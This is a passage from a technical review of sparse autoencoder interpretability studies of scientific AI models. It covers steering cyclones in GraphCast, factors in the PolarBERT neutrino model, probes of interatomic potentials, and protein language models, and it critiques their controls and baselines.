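At layer 8, they split each node's embedding $x$ into the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the leftover error $x - \hat{x}$. They multiplied the activation $z_j$ of the cyclone factor by $1 + \gamma$, decoded the edited code to get $\hat{x}'$, and added the original error back:

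$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x}) = x + \gamma\, z_j\, d_j .$$

Because the formula keeps the SAE's reconstruction error, setting $\gamma = 0$ leaves the forecast unchanged. Without the error term, the imperfect reconstruction would change the forecast even with no edit. The formula also leaves nodes where the factor is inactive unchanged, so the edit moves with the storm.

The remaining layers then ran as usual, and the prediction became the input for the next step. MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the edit at each of 40 six-hour steps, using $\gamma$ values of −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Higher values produced stronger winds and lower central pressure. At all but the highest value, the storm kept roughly to its path and died out over land. The other cyclones they tried responded similarly.

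At $\gamma = 0.5$, the storm grew out of control and became unphysical, probably because of feedback. A stronger storm activates the factor more, which makes the next edit larger. In the extreme case where every boost carried over in full, ten steps would multiply the activation by 58 at 0.5, compared with 1.6 at 0.05.

They checked the edited forecasts against three physical laws:

- **Mass continuity.** Air that flows into a region horizontally has to leave it vertically, $\nabla_h \cdot \mathbf{v}_h + \partial\omega/\partial p = 0$, where $\mathbf{v}_h$ is the horizontal wind and $\omega$ is vertical motion measured in pressure.
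- **Hydrostatic balance.** Pressure falls with height at a rate set by the weight of the air, $\partial p/\partial z = -\rho g$. ERA5 itself departs from this slightly, by around 0.1 K when expressed as a temperature.
- **Gradient wind balance.** Around a cyclone's eye, the inward pull of the pressure gradient balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces,

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v ,$$

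where $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the speed of the circling wind and $f$ the strength of the Coriolis effect.

The edited forecasts largely obeyed the first two laws, and at intermediate values of $\gamma$ they also kept the gradient wind balance. That balance is the hardest of the three to keep because it isn't linear. Fifty kilometres from the eye, at 28 degrees north, raising the wind by 25%, from 40 to 50 metres per second, requires a pressure surface about 54% steeper, so an edit that scaled up wind and pressure by the same percentage would fail.

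### Do later layers repair the storm?

MacMillan and Ouellette do not determine whether these results come from the factor itself or from GraphCast's ability to repair a disturbance. GraphCast runs eight more rounds of message passing after the edit, which could adjust the wind to fit the new pressure.

*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) applies a weather model's own decoder to its intermediate layers and shows that the forecast takes shape gradually. The shift in the cyclone factors towards the storm's later position also suggests this.

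But repair by the later layers can't explain everything, because the storm's strength rose and fell with $\gamma$ instead of returning to its usual level. The factor probably controls how strong the storm is, while the rest of the network helps to make it physically consistent. Decoding the edited embedding immediately after layer 8 might show how much of that consistency is already there. MacMillan and Ouellette did not run the random-direction control, so it is unknown whether GraphCast would make any disturbance equally consistent.

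Gu and Last used more controls when they edited two other factors, one associated with convection (rising moist air) and one with rotating air near the surface. To assign such labels, they compared each factor with weather maps rotated by 127 different angles. Rotating a map keeps the weather's smoothness but breaks its alignment with the factor, so it is a much better null test than shuffling.

For seven rapidly strengthening cyclones, Gu and Last reduced each factor to its normal level on storm-free days. The predicted storms then deepened by a median of 2.5 hPa less for the convection factor and 3.0 hPa less for the rotation factor. Reducing other factors that are active about equally often worldwide changed the storms by less than 0.1 hPa. However, inside the storms those control factors reach only about 2% of the level of the convection factors, so there was almost nothing to remove.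 A fairer control would edit random directions by the same amount, but Gu and Last did this only for a group of three convection factors.

They also amplified the factors to correct GraphCast's tendency to predict storms that are too weak. With the best amplification for each storm, the convection factor cut the error in central pressure by a median of 51% and the rotation factor by 42%. Because the best amplification isn't known in advance, they also chose it for each storm using only the other six storms.

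| Forecast | Median error (hPa) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.4 |
| Convection factor amplified | 7.4 |
| Rotation factor amplified | 2.5 |
| Average error of the other storms added back | 2.3 |

The convection factor now makes the forecast worse, and the rotation factor does about as well as a simple statistical correction. Steering has the advantage of changing the whole storm, while the correction changes only the reported pressure. The improvement adds little evidence about what the factors mean, because GraphCast made these storms too weak and any edit that deepened them by the right amount would have helped.

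### Other weather and climate models

In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) trained two SAEs on SONNY, a smaller weather transformer. One was an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty, and the other, KAN-SAE, replaced the ReLU with a separate learned curve for each factor. Cheon reports that 975 of 1,024 factors were live in KAN-SAE and 566 in the ordinary SAE. These counts are not comparable, because a KAN-SAE factor counts as live if its learned curve is large enough, not if it is ever active. The typical KAN-SAE factor was active on 51 of 53 test days, which is a lot for a code meant to be sparse.

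A KAN-SAE factor for European heatwaves peaked within 2 degrees of the centre of the June 2019 heatwave, whereas the ordinary SAE's closest factor was 51 degrees away. For Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, both SAEs had a factor within 3 degrees of the storm. Adding the heatwave factor's direction to the embeddings warmed the forecast for Europe by up to 1.42 K on average, almost exactly in proportion to the size of the edit. Cheon takes this as a sign that the factor encodes heatwave intensity. But Cheon made the edit at the last full-width block, close to the output, where many directions would probably have a roughly proportional effect. Adding random directions would again be the natural control.

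*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuroraScope, a set of SAEs trained on a version of Aurora that forecasts air pollution, with one SAE for each of 48 transformer blocks. The SAEs explain 99.7% of the variance in the outermost stages of the network and about 78% in the deepest. Some factors follow the boundary between day and night, and others resemble plumes. One factor is active almost entirely along a single band of latitude, which looks like an artefact.

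Removing the factor with the largest share of the embedding at any one location changed surface ozone by 0.84 parts per billion on average, and by as much as 24 in single grid cells. It also changed nitrogen dioxide and the other pollutants, in patterns that followed coastlines and large-scale winds more than any chemical process. The model may be partly responsible, since a factor is unlikely to follow a chemical process that the model has not learned properly. The model sometimes predicts negative concentrations. When the researchers added nitrogen oxides everywhere, it correctly lowered ozone in most places but predicted values below zero in some.

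Fixed geography is a problem for all these studies, since a factor that marks a region will correlate with whatever weather is common there. *SAE-Xplainers* (Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in SAEs for fires, cyclones and atmospheric rivers. For each factor, it learns if-then rules that predict from the weather inputs whether the factor is active. The negative examples come from places near the positive ones, so a rule based only on the region can't succeed. The same sampling would be a useful test of GraphCast's sea-ice factors, which would have to distinguish ice from open water a short distance away.

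## Which factors survive strict tests in a neutrino-detector model?

After MacMillan and Ouellette edited a factor in GraphCast, the model ran eight more rounds of message passing, which could have undone the edit's effects. PolarBERT, a model that estimates which direction a neutrino came from, allows a cleaner experiment because its estimate depends only on one list of 256 numbers. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained an SAE on that list and found a few factors that follow physical properties of an event even after strict controls. Editing those factors hardly changed the accuracy of the estimated direction.

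### Pulses of light in the ice

Neutrinos rarely interact with matter, so neutrino detectors have to be very large. Timiryasov, Tastet and Ruchayskiy (2024) built the model, PolarBERT, for data from IceCube, a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole that contains 5,160 light sensors. When a neutrino hits an atom in the ice, it produces charged particles that give off a faint flash. The light forms a long track in some events and a compact burst in others.

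The detector records the light as pulses. Each pulse has a sensor number, an arrival time, a charge (a measure of how much light arrived) and an *auxiliary* flag. The flag means no neighbouring sensor on the same string recorded light within a microsecond. Flagged pulses are more likely to be noise, though some are real light.

The events are simulated, so researchers know each neutrino's true direction. *Public Kaggle Competition "IceCube – Neutrinos in Deep Ice"* (IceCube Collaboration, 2023) describes the dataset, which contains 138 million events. Nobody selected them for quality, so they range from bright tracks to recordings of pure noise.

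PolarBERT is a transformer with eight blocks that takes up to 127 pulses per event. In pretraining, it learned to fill in hidden sensor numbers and to predict the event's total charge. Further training adapted it to predict direction. The network also carries one extra vector that gathers information from all the pulses. After the last block, a small network called the *direction head* converts this vector's 256 numbers into a direction.

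### Choosing an SAE without labels

The SAE has 1,024 factors, and BatchTopK keeps an average of 16 active per event. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tried three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. They chose among them without physical labels, using only measures such as reconstruction error and the number of dead factors.

The chosen SAE explains 99.4% of the variance. Replacing the summary with the SAE's reconstruction moves the predicted direction by 0.65 degrees on average, while replacing it with the average summary of all events moves the prediction by about 56 degrees. The SAE therefore keeps nearly everything the direction head uses, which matters for interpreting the null results below.

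The researchers kept separate events for each stage, from 75% of a million for training the SAE to 2% for the interventions. The main concepts were:

- **Clean events**, in which flagged pulses make up less than 5% of the pulses and less than 5% of the charge.
- **Auxiliary-dominated events**, in which they make up more than 90% of the pulses and more than 80% of the charge.
- **Bright and dim events**, which the researchers separated by total charge within the clean group.

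To pass, a factor needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 in the search data and had to stay selective after matching on up to five variables: the number of pulses, the total charge, the number of unflagged pulses, and the two angles that give the neutrino's true direction.

### What passed

| Concept | AUROC | After matching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean events | 0.91 | 0.79 | passed |
| Clean events, second factor | 0.69 | 0.84 | survived matching, but below 0.75 |
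| Auxiliary-dominated events | 0.84 | 0.85 | passed |
| Depth in the ice, layer 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | passed |
| Depth in the ice, last layer | 0.60 | – | failed |
| High total charge | 0.53 | 0.52 | failed |

The first factor is called "bright-clean" because it responds to brightness as well as cleanliness. In a further test on clean events alone, it still separated bright events from dim ones with an AUROC of 0.82.

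The name fits the factor's strongest activations best. Clean events are 15.4 times as common in its top 1% as they are overall, so they can make up at most 6.5% of all events. The factor is active on 13.9% of events, so more than half of those don't meet the definition of clean.

The auxiliary factor's AUROC of 0.85 comes from an easier test with looser matching, which left out the number of unflagged pulses. Clean and auxiliary-dominated events differ so much in that number that matching on it leaves no pairs to compare. The looser matching raised the AUROC, which can happen because matching changes which events are compared. The bright-clean factor also reappeared more reliably than the auxiliary factor when the researchers retrained the SAE.

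Whether any factor passes for depth depends on the layer. An SAE trained on the summary after layer 2 has a factor that separates events by depth almost perfectly, but no factor in the last layer's SAE passes. Later layers may still contain the information, spread over several factors or held in the vectors for individual pulses.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also altered the events. Adding artificial flagged pulses raised the auxiliary factor and lowered the bright-clean factor. Deleting pulses at random also lowered the bright-clean factor. These tests support the factors' names better than correlation alone does, because other properties of the event stayed fixed.

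It is less clear that the network had to learn any of this. Each pulse in the input includes its charge and auxiliary flag, so a network that roughly averages its input would already contain the share of flagged pulses. The study compares PolarBERT before and after its training on direction, but not with an untrained copy. Before that training, a linear probe recovered total charge with an $R^2$ of 0.997, which is unsurprising because the network had been pretrained to predict it. Afterwards the $R^2$ was 0.960, so learning to predict direction seems to have removed a little information about charge.

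### What failed

Most of the 1,024 factors matched none of the concepts tested. Factor 973 nearly qualified as a brightness factor. Its average activation rose steadily from low-charge to high-charge groups of events, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the correlation across single events was only 0.05. Averaging over thousands of events removes almost all the scatter, so even a tiny dependence on charge can produce a nearly perfect trend. The tenth principal component of the summary separated high-charge from low-charge events far better, with an AUROC of 0.85. It did about as well as the SAE on auxiliary-dominated events and somewhat worse on clean ones.

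The same caution applies to the two large families of factors that the researchers used in their interventions. They divided events into ten groups by the share of flagged pulses, and found 194 factors whose average activation falls almost steadily across the groups and 135 whose average rises. Taken individually, few of these would pass as factors for any particular property.

No factor passed the tests for event shape (long track or compact burst). The dataset doesn't label shape, so the researchers calculated substitutes from the pulses. A linear probe on the summary recovered one of these, how closely the light follows a straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.52. The best single factor reached 0.12, and it took about 128 factors to get 90% of what the full code provides. Information about the duration of the light was more concentrated, and the best factor for it reached 0.36.

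Direction also failed, although PolarBERT was trained to predict it. Of 91 factors active often enough to test, 52 responded most to one broad horizontal direction and nine to two opposite ones. None showed the sixfold pattern that the detector's hexagonal layout might produce, and no direction factor survived matching. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues suspect that the sample's events are unevenly distributed across directions. Another possibility is that many overlapping factors each cover part of the sky, like the partial tiling of years that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. The summary does contain information about direction, because a linear probe predicts direction from it with a mean error of 61 degrees, compared with 59 for the direction head.

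### Removing factors barely affects the direction

The researchers set the bright-clean factor to zero, decoded the edited code and passed the result to the direction head. The average error rose by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees when they removed other factors that are active about equally often. Removing all 194 factors of the clean family lowered the error by 0.02 degrees, and removing the 135 auxiliary factors lowered it by 0.01 degrees.

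Overwriting factors had just as little effect. Replacing the bright-clean factor's values in auxiliary-dominated events with those from clean events changed the error by about 0.01 degrees. Replacing the auxiliary factor's values in clean events with those from auxiliary-dominated events changed it by 0.02 degrees. The largest change was 0.12 degrees, from swapping the bright-clean factor's values between bright and dim events. None of these effects stood out from the controls.

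These figures are changes in the average *error*, which is less sensitive than it may seem. Suppose an edit moves every prediction by a small angle $\delta$ in a random direction. Some predictions then land closer to the truth and others further away, and for events with an error of $\theta$ the average error rises by only about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{4}\cot\theta .$$

If the predictions start 20 degrees off and move by 2 degrees, the average error rises by about 0.05 degrees. The results therefore don't rule out shifts of a degree or two in individual predictions, but they make it very unlikely that the direction head depends heavily on these factors.

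Factor 973 had failed as a brightness factor, but it did affect the model's direction estimates. Setting it to zero raised the error by 15 degrees on bright clean events and 11 degrees on dim ones. Raising it also increased the error, so the direction head works best at the factor's natural value and doesn't use higher values as a sign of more light. Like GraphCast's most important mesh factor, factor 973 may supply an offset that later steps rely on.

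An SAE trained only to rebuild the summary might miss information that the direction head uses. The researchers therefore trained four more SAEs to preserve the predicted direction. Two were trained only for this, and they contained 16 and 11 factors whose removal changed the direction, none of which matched a tested concept. The other two were also trained to rebuild the summary. Each had a bright-clean factor, but it was not among the six factors that affected direction.

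### A direction with no name

To find out what the direction head does depend on, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues calculated how strongly its output responds to small changes in the summary. For event $i$, the matrix $J_i$ contains the rate at which each coordinate of the predicted direction changes with each of the 256 numbers. They combined 8,000 events into

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^\top J_i ,$$

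whose leading eigenvector is the direction in embedding space that affects the output most, by this average. It accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity on a second set of events, and the axis calculated from that second set differed by only 5.6 degrees, where two random directions would be about 90 degrees apart.

This axis does not match anything the researchers could name. Its cosine similarity is at most 0.15 with any validated factor and about 0.1 with the probe for total charge. It aligns more closely with the two largest principal components, with cosine similarities of 0.62 and 0.52.

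The conference abstract *Sparse autoencoders for a neutrino foundation model* (Ioannou-Nikolaides and Bonnet-Guerrini, 2026) describes the direction head as "relying instead on a single axis with no simple physical meaning". That is too strong for most events. The axis explains 0% of the median event's own sensitivity, and the mean across events is 15%. A minority of very sensitive events determines the axis because it comes from an average of squared sensitivities, in which an event ten times as sensitive as another counts a hundred times as much.

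### The same factors matter for predicting the error

Knowing whether an event is bright and clean may help little in estimating where the neutrino came from, but it should help a lot in judging how reliable the estimate is. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore kept PolarBERT frozen and trained a second small network, the *uncertainty head*, to predict the direction head's error from the same 256 numbers. The target was $\log(1 + \text{error in degrees})$, so adding a constant to the output multiplies one plus the predicted error by a fixed factor.

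| Factors removed | Change in direction error | Effect on (1 + predicted error) |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean factor | +0.03° | × 1.36 |
| 194 clean factors | −0.02° | × 2.18 |
| Auxiliary factor | 0.00° | × 0.94 |
| 135 auxiliary factors | −0.01° | × 0.92 |

On average, removing the bright-clean factor raises a predicted error of 10 degrees to 14. Every change in the last column has the expected sign. Predicted error rises when there is less evidence that an event is clean and falls when there is less evidence of noise.

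A network *encodes* a property if a suitable model can recover it from the embedding. An output *uses* the property if changing how the embedding represents it changes that output. PolarBERT's summary encodes cleanliness, and the uncertainty head uses it, but the direction head apparently uses little or none of it. A claim that "the model uses" a factor is therefore incomplete unless it names the output. Most of the molecular studies showed only that a property was encoded, and SynFlowNet's size factor might affect its choice of reaction, its decision to stop, or neither.

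The uncertainty head is a kind of supervised probe, added after PolarBERT was trained. Its dependence on the bright-clean factor shows that the information is present and helps predict error, but not that PolarBERT ever relied on it. The interventions also affect only the last step. Earlier blocks might use the auxiliary flag to discount noisy pulses, and the summary would then already reflect the benefit. Flipping flags in the input and measuring the predicted direction would test this.

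### Selecting the best events

The uncertainty head is useful for selecting events with accurate direction estimates. Without any selection, the median error in direction is 51.3 degrees, partly because many events are faint or noisy. Keeping the 20% of events with the highest total charge, the best single observable, reduces the median to 20.2 degrees, while keeping the 20% with the lowest predicted error reduces it to 3.2 degrees. Keeping half of the events gives a median of 37.7 degrees when selecting by charge and 11.2 degrees when selecting by predicted error.

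A single observable is a weak baseline for a model with 256 inputs. The researchers also trained a classifier on pulse count, total charge, the two measures of auxiliary activity and one angle of the true direction. It separated the best-reconstructed quarter of events from the worst with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.925 for the uncertainty head. So the summary contains more information than these five quantities, but the researchers don't report the median error for events selected with that classifier.

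The SAE contributes nothing to the figure of 3.2 degrees, since a plain linear model on the summary does equally well. The bright-clean factor alone ranks events poorly because it is zero on 86% of them. The SAE does help explain the result, but the interventions measured how far the predicted error moved, not how well it ranks events. Removing the clean factors and repeating the 20% selection would show how much of the improvement depends on them.

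### Particle jets and galaxies

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues describe their work as the first SAE study of a particle-physics foundation model. Earlier work in the field used other methods on models that classify *jets*, the narrow sprays of particles produced by collisions. In *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2025) used principal components and an ordinary autoencoder to compare a jet classifier's 64-number summary with physical observables.

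Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained linear probes on a transformer that recognises jets from top quarks. A top quark decays into three parts, but the embedding encoded measures of two-part structure better than measures of three-part structure. They suggest that the network detects the W boson, which decays into two of the three parts. They also found that six of the model's 16 attention heads alone keep 97.3% of its AUROC, although about 4% of random sets of six did at least as well. The probes measure what the network encodes and the attention-head test measures which parts it uses, but no experiment has linked the two by editing only two-part structure.

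Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, trained SAEs on two models of galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope. For each SAE factor and principal component, they took the strongest Spearman correlation with any label from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape. In the model trained on those volunteers' answers, the five largest principal components averaged 0.62 and the five most active SAE factors averaged 0.40. Over the top 64 of each, the principal components averaged 0.18 and the SAE factors 0.30. Part of this reversal occurs because the first few principal components capture as much variance as possible.

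The second model learned only by filling in hidden parts of images, so its matches with the labels can't come from training on them. These matches were stronger, at 0.52 for the SAE and 0.43 for the principal components. But most of the best ones were with labels for artefacts such as saturated stars, which cover many pixels and are important for rebuilding an image. Wu and Walmsley did no interventions, so the matches show only that information about the labels is encoded.

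In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) started from a property that the model, AION-1, certainly uses. AION-1 receives a galaxy's image and a map of where the survey's software detected an object. Moving the map by 25 pixels without changing the image lowered the estimated brightness by a median of 79%. Kendiukhov then tried to reverse this drop by adding a direction to the embeddings halfway through the encoder.

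For each of 15 SAEs, Kendiukhov built this direction from the factors that were most active when the map was correct. The resulting directions restored between 26% and 75% of the lost brightness, with a median of 52%, and changing only the seed could change the result by 18 percentage points. A random direction of the same length restored 13%, so the factors carried relevant information. However, subtracting the average embedding with a displaced map from the average with a correct one gave a direction that restored 64%, more than 13 of the 15 SAEs did. Principal components restored 68% to 73%. The subtraction is a demanding baseline because it directly measures the change that the edit has to reverse.

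Reconstruction quality did not predict which SAE would work best. The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error restored 54%. The SAE that restored the most had nearly three times that error, and only about a tenth of its factors were alive. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction, as in the PolarBERT study, would have missed the one that gave the most control over AION-1.

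## What do factors follow in models of materials, proteins and cells?

In the PolarBERT study, researchers could compare factors with exact values because a simulator had produced every event. Models of crystals allow almost the same comparison, since physicists can calculate a crystal's properties from quantum mechanics. In biology, researchers more often compare factors with labels that curators have entered in a database, such as "kinase" or "transmembrane". SAEs have been trained on models of proteins, DNA and cells but, as of December 2026, apparently not on crystal networks or on networks that predict the forces between atoms. But researchers have learned a good deal about the embeddings of those networks from probes, and the results suggest what an SAE would find.

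### What training adds to a crystal's embedding

A *machine-learned interatomic potential* predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the force on each one from their elements and positions. It is usually a graph network, and it is trained to reproduce the results of density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation that is fairly accurate but slow. "Universal" potentials are meant to cover the whole periodic table.

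Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, passed 154,875 crystals through two universal potentials, ORB-v3 and UMA-S. They then trained probes to predict nine properties from the embeddings, using sets of decision trees, which can pick up nonlinear patterns. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on descriptors of chemical composition alone and on embeddings from the same two networks with random weights. The table shows six of the nine properties, with F1 scores for crystal system and $R^2$ for the rest. The last column is the trained network's score minus the untrained network's.

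| Property | Composition only | ORB-v3 | UMA-S | Gain over random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy above hull | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.38–0.41 |
| Band gap | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.27–0.30 |
| Crystal system | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Density | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Bulk modulus (stiffness) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Magnetic-moment density | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.03–0.06 |

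Density, like molecular weight in SynFlowNet, needs almost no training. It depends on which atoms a crystal contains and how tightly they pack, and the input specifies both.

Energy above hull measures how unstable a crystal is. It gains the most from training, but it is also very close to what the networks trained on:

$$E_{\text{above hull}} = E - E_{\text{hull}}(\text{composition}).$$

Here $E$ is the crystal's energy per atom, and $E_{\text{hull}}$ is the lowest energy per atom of any mixture of known crystals with the same overall composition. A potential learns to predict $E$, and $E_{\text{hull}}$ is the same for every crystal of that composition, so the large gain mostly confirms that the networks learned their task. Even at an $R^2$ of 0.96, the typical error is 90 meV per atom, too large to decide whether a crystal near the hull is stable.

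The band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, is more interesting because neither network trained on it. The untrained networks scored about 0.6 (the trained scores minus the gains), below the 0.70 from composition alone. Training therefore added about 0.2 over composition, and comparing only with the untrained networks would overstate the gain. Nearly half of the crystals are metals with a gap of zero, but the probes did more than recognise metals, since $R^2$ among the non-metals was still 0.86 for ORB-v3 and 0.88 for UMA-S.

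For crystal system (one of seven classes of symmetry), training may not have helped ORB-v3. The gain of about 0.2 compares the trained and untrained networks at the layer that suited the trained one. At its own best setting, the untrained network scored 0.68, higher than the trained network's 0.62. An SAE study that compared factors from trained and untrained networks at a single layer could overstate the benefit of training in the same way.

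### Elements, orientation and the choice of layer

An SAE on an early layer would probably learn factors that mostly correspond to elements. In the early layers of both potentials, an atom's nearest neighbours in embedding space are atoms of the same element, and in ORB-v3 a clustering algorithm recovered the elements almost perfectly. An iron factor in these layers would therefore be no more surprising than a chlorine factor in a SMILES model.

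In later layers, the element clusters break up and the band gap becomes easier to predict. But the crystals do not cluster by band gap or any other property, and linear probes did substantially worse than decision trees at predicting band gap and crystal system. A single factor is about as limited as a linear probe, so it probably would not follow the band gap closely.

Part of UMA-S's embedding rotates with the crystal, which poses a further problem. Probes on the full embedding classified crystal systems with an F1 of 0.90, but this fell to 0.41 when Stepurko and Laulainen rotated the crystals, because the probes had relied on the orientation in which the database stores each structure. Probes that used only the lengths of the rotating parts, which rotation does not change, went from 0.83 to 0.81 on the same test. An SAE trained on the full embedding could therefore produce a factor that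 seems to track cubic crystals but responds mainly to their stored orientation, much as MolFormer's position factors respond to where a SMILES string begins.

### Charges and bonds

*In the age of big data and AI* (Al-Fahdi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) looked at single atoms and pairs of atoms instead of whole crystals. The paper ran the potential MACE on 5,978 non-metallic crystals and applied principal component analysis to its atom embeddings, which have 256 numbers each. The first component correlated with the atom's electric charge at −0.79, and the second correlated with a standard measure of the energy in the atom's bonds at 0.72. Linear probes on the whole embedding predicted the charge with an $R^2$ of 0.97 and the bond energy with 0.95, although MACE receives neither quantity as input.

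They conclude that MACE learned about bonding while learning to predict energies. That is plausible, but the tests include neither an untrained network nor a baseline, so they cannot show how much MACE learned and how much its inputs already provided. An atom's element alone is a good guide to its charge, since oxygen in a crystal is nearly always negative and sodium nearly always positive. An easy baseline would be to assign every atom the average charge of its element, and I would want to see that result before calling the first component a charge axis.

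Their test of Allegro, a potential that assigns an energy to each pair of nearby atoms, goes a little further. Allegro's pair energies correlated more strongly with bond energy (0.82) than with the distance between the atoms (0.64), so they reflect more than distance. But bond energy also depends on which two elements are bonded, and Allegro receives the elements as input. A linear probe on Allegro's pair embeddings reached an $R^2$ of 0.99, but part of that score comes from telling bonded pairs from distant ones, since the data contain about 54 pairs per atom and most are too far apart to count as bonded. A test on nearest neighbours alone would be stricter.

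There is also no single correct value to compare a factor with. Quantum mechanics does not define a unique charge for an atom in a crystal, or a unique bond, and chemists use several competing formulas. Fluid dynamicists do the same for vortices. Reassuringly, two different formulas for charge, Mulliken's and Löwdin's, gave the same correlation of −0.79 with the first component.

### Would another potential have the same factors?

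In *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a linear map can rebuild one potential's atom embeddings from another's. The error, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and normally at most 1, averaged 0.66 across four potentials. They scaled each set of embeddings to a total variance of 1, so the squared error is the share of variance the map misses, here about 44%. Fitting a separate map to each small neighbourhood, which allows for curved relationships, lowered the average error to 0.37, or about 14% of the variance. Versions of MACE trained on different data were much more alike, with errors of 0.31 and 0.12.

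Yet potentials with different embeddings can contain similar information about commonly requested properties. Stepurko and Laulainen linearly mapped one potential's embeddings into the space of a second, then applied probes trained on the second. The score changed by at most 0.06 in 17 of 18 cases.

The two results are consistent if much of what differs between potentials has little to do with these properties. Chorna and colleagues point out that training constrains the embedding only weakly, so a network could in principle store the energy in one entry and fill the rest with unrelated information about the structure. An SAE has to reconstruct the whole embedding, including whatever is specific to one network. I therefore expect many of its factors to match no known property and have no counterpart in another potential.

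In an SAE trained on whole crystals, many of the factors that match a physical property would probably match composition. Hagemann, Ueltzen and colleagues averaged MACE's embeddings over the atoms in each crystal (*Representations from Pretrained Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials as Coarse Coordinates*, 2026). They then compressed the averages with random projections and trained small networks to recover each crystal's composition, lattice and space group (one of 230 possible symmetries). Composition was the easiest to recover, partly because averaging preserves the proportions of different atom types even in an untrained network.

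Space group predictions from the embeddings were correct for 35–40% of crystals in a varied dataset and 55–58% in a carbon-only dataset. The carbon crystals all have the same composition, so the embeddings seem to contain some structural information too, provided that always guessing the most common space group would be clearly less accurate. An SAE study could use a similar test by comparing crystals with the same formula but different structures, because a factor that follows only composition cannot vary among them.

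### Protein factors and protein families

A protein is a chain of amino acids, drawn from 20 standard kinds, that folds into a particular shape. Protein language models such as ESM-2 learn from the sequences alone, by filling in hidden amino acids. Researchers can still compare the models' factors with physical properties, such as how hydrophobic (water-repelling) an amino acid is, how exposed it is to water in the folded protein, or which other amino acids it touches.

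The best-documented matches are between factors and labels. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) found many factors closely associated with terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. The language model Claude labelled other factors with protein families, such as the NAD kinases, or functions, such as the perception of smell and taste. In every SAE they trained, the factors were more interpretable than ESM-2's neurons.

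A factor for NAD kinases need not reflect a physical property. Members of a protein family descend from a common ancestor and usually have similar sequences, so the factor could depend on sequence similarity alone. The natural baseline is a standard search for similar sequences. A stricter test would hold out whole families, as a scaffold-disjoint split holds out whole scaffolds for molecules.

The associations appear at all levels of the Gene Ontology, from specific terms to broad ones, but an association with a broad term can result from one with a specific term. A protein with a specific term also has the broader terms above it, so every NAD kinase is also an enzyme. Suppose a factor is active on 20 NAD kinases and 40% of all proteins are enzymes. The chance that 20 random proteins are all enzymes is $0.4^{20}$, or about one in 100 million. The factor therefore has a very significant association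 with "enzyme", even though it is inactive on nearly all enzymes.

### Structure prediction and pairs of amino acids

Boltz-2 predicts the 3D structure of a protein together with the small molecules bound to it, so we would expect its embeddings to contain more information about shape. It has one embedding for each *token* (roughly, an amino acid or an atom of a small molecule) and one for each pair of tokens. A complex with 300 tokens has 90,000 pairs, so a separate sparse code for every pair is impractical.

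Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, therefore gave each token $i$ a single code $h_i$ and rebuilt the embedding of each pair as a sum,

$$\hat z_{ij} = R\,h_i + C\,h_j + b ,$$

where $R$ and $C$ are learned matrices and $b$ is a learned offset. This limits what the SAE can represent. For any four tokens,

$$\hat z_{12} + \hat z_{34} = \hat z_{14} + \hat z_{32} ,$$

because both sides add up the same terms. Suppose Boltz-2 stores contact along one direction, as 1 for pairs that touch and 0 for pairs that don't, and that token 1 touches 2 and token 3 touches 4. The left side should be 2 and the right side 0. The closest PairSAE can get is 0.5 for all four pairs. Its codes can record that an amino acid touches something, but its reconstruction cannot show which one.

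They compared the factors with UniProt, a curated database that marks sites and regions along each protein. The best factor for one type of protease active site had an F1 of 0.93. The best for disulfide bonds had 0.79, and the best for transmembrane regions, the parts of a protein that cross a cell membrane, had 0.58. Each label has some physics behind it, but there are simpler explanations for the matches:

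- A disulfide bond joins two amino acids of the same kind, cysteines. A factor that marked every cysteine would also have an F1 of 0.79 if 65% of the cysteines in the test proteins were in such bonds.
- The inside of a membrane is oily, so transmembrane regions consist largely of hydrophobic amino acids. A running average of hydrophobicity, looked up in a table, would find many of them.
- The example shown for the protease factor is HIV protease, which appears in many nearly identical structures. The test complexes were a random selection, so close relatives could also be in the data used to choose the factor.

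At layer 33, the best factor reached an F1 of at least 0.5 for 29.1% of all labels, compared with 0.8% for the best ESM-2 neuron. A second score, adapted from a method in *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024), an SAE study of ESM-2, uses recall over whole complexes instead of tokens. By that score, the figures were 53.2% for factors and 19.7% for neurons, so the factors' advantage shrank from 36-fold to less than threefold.

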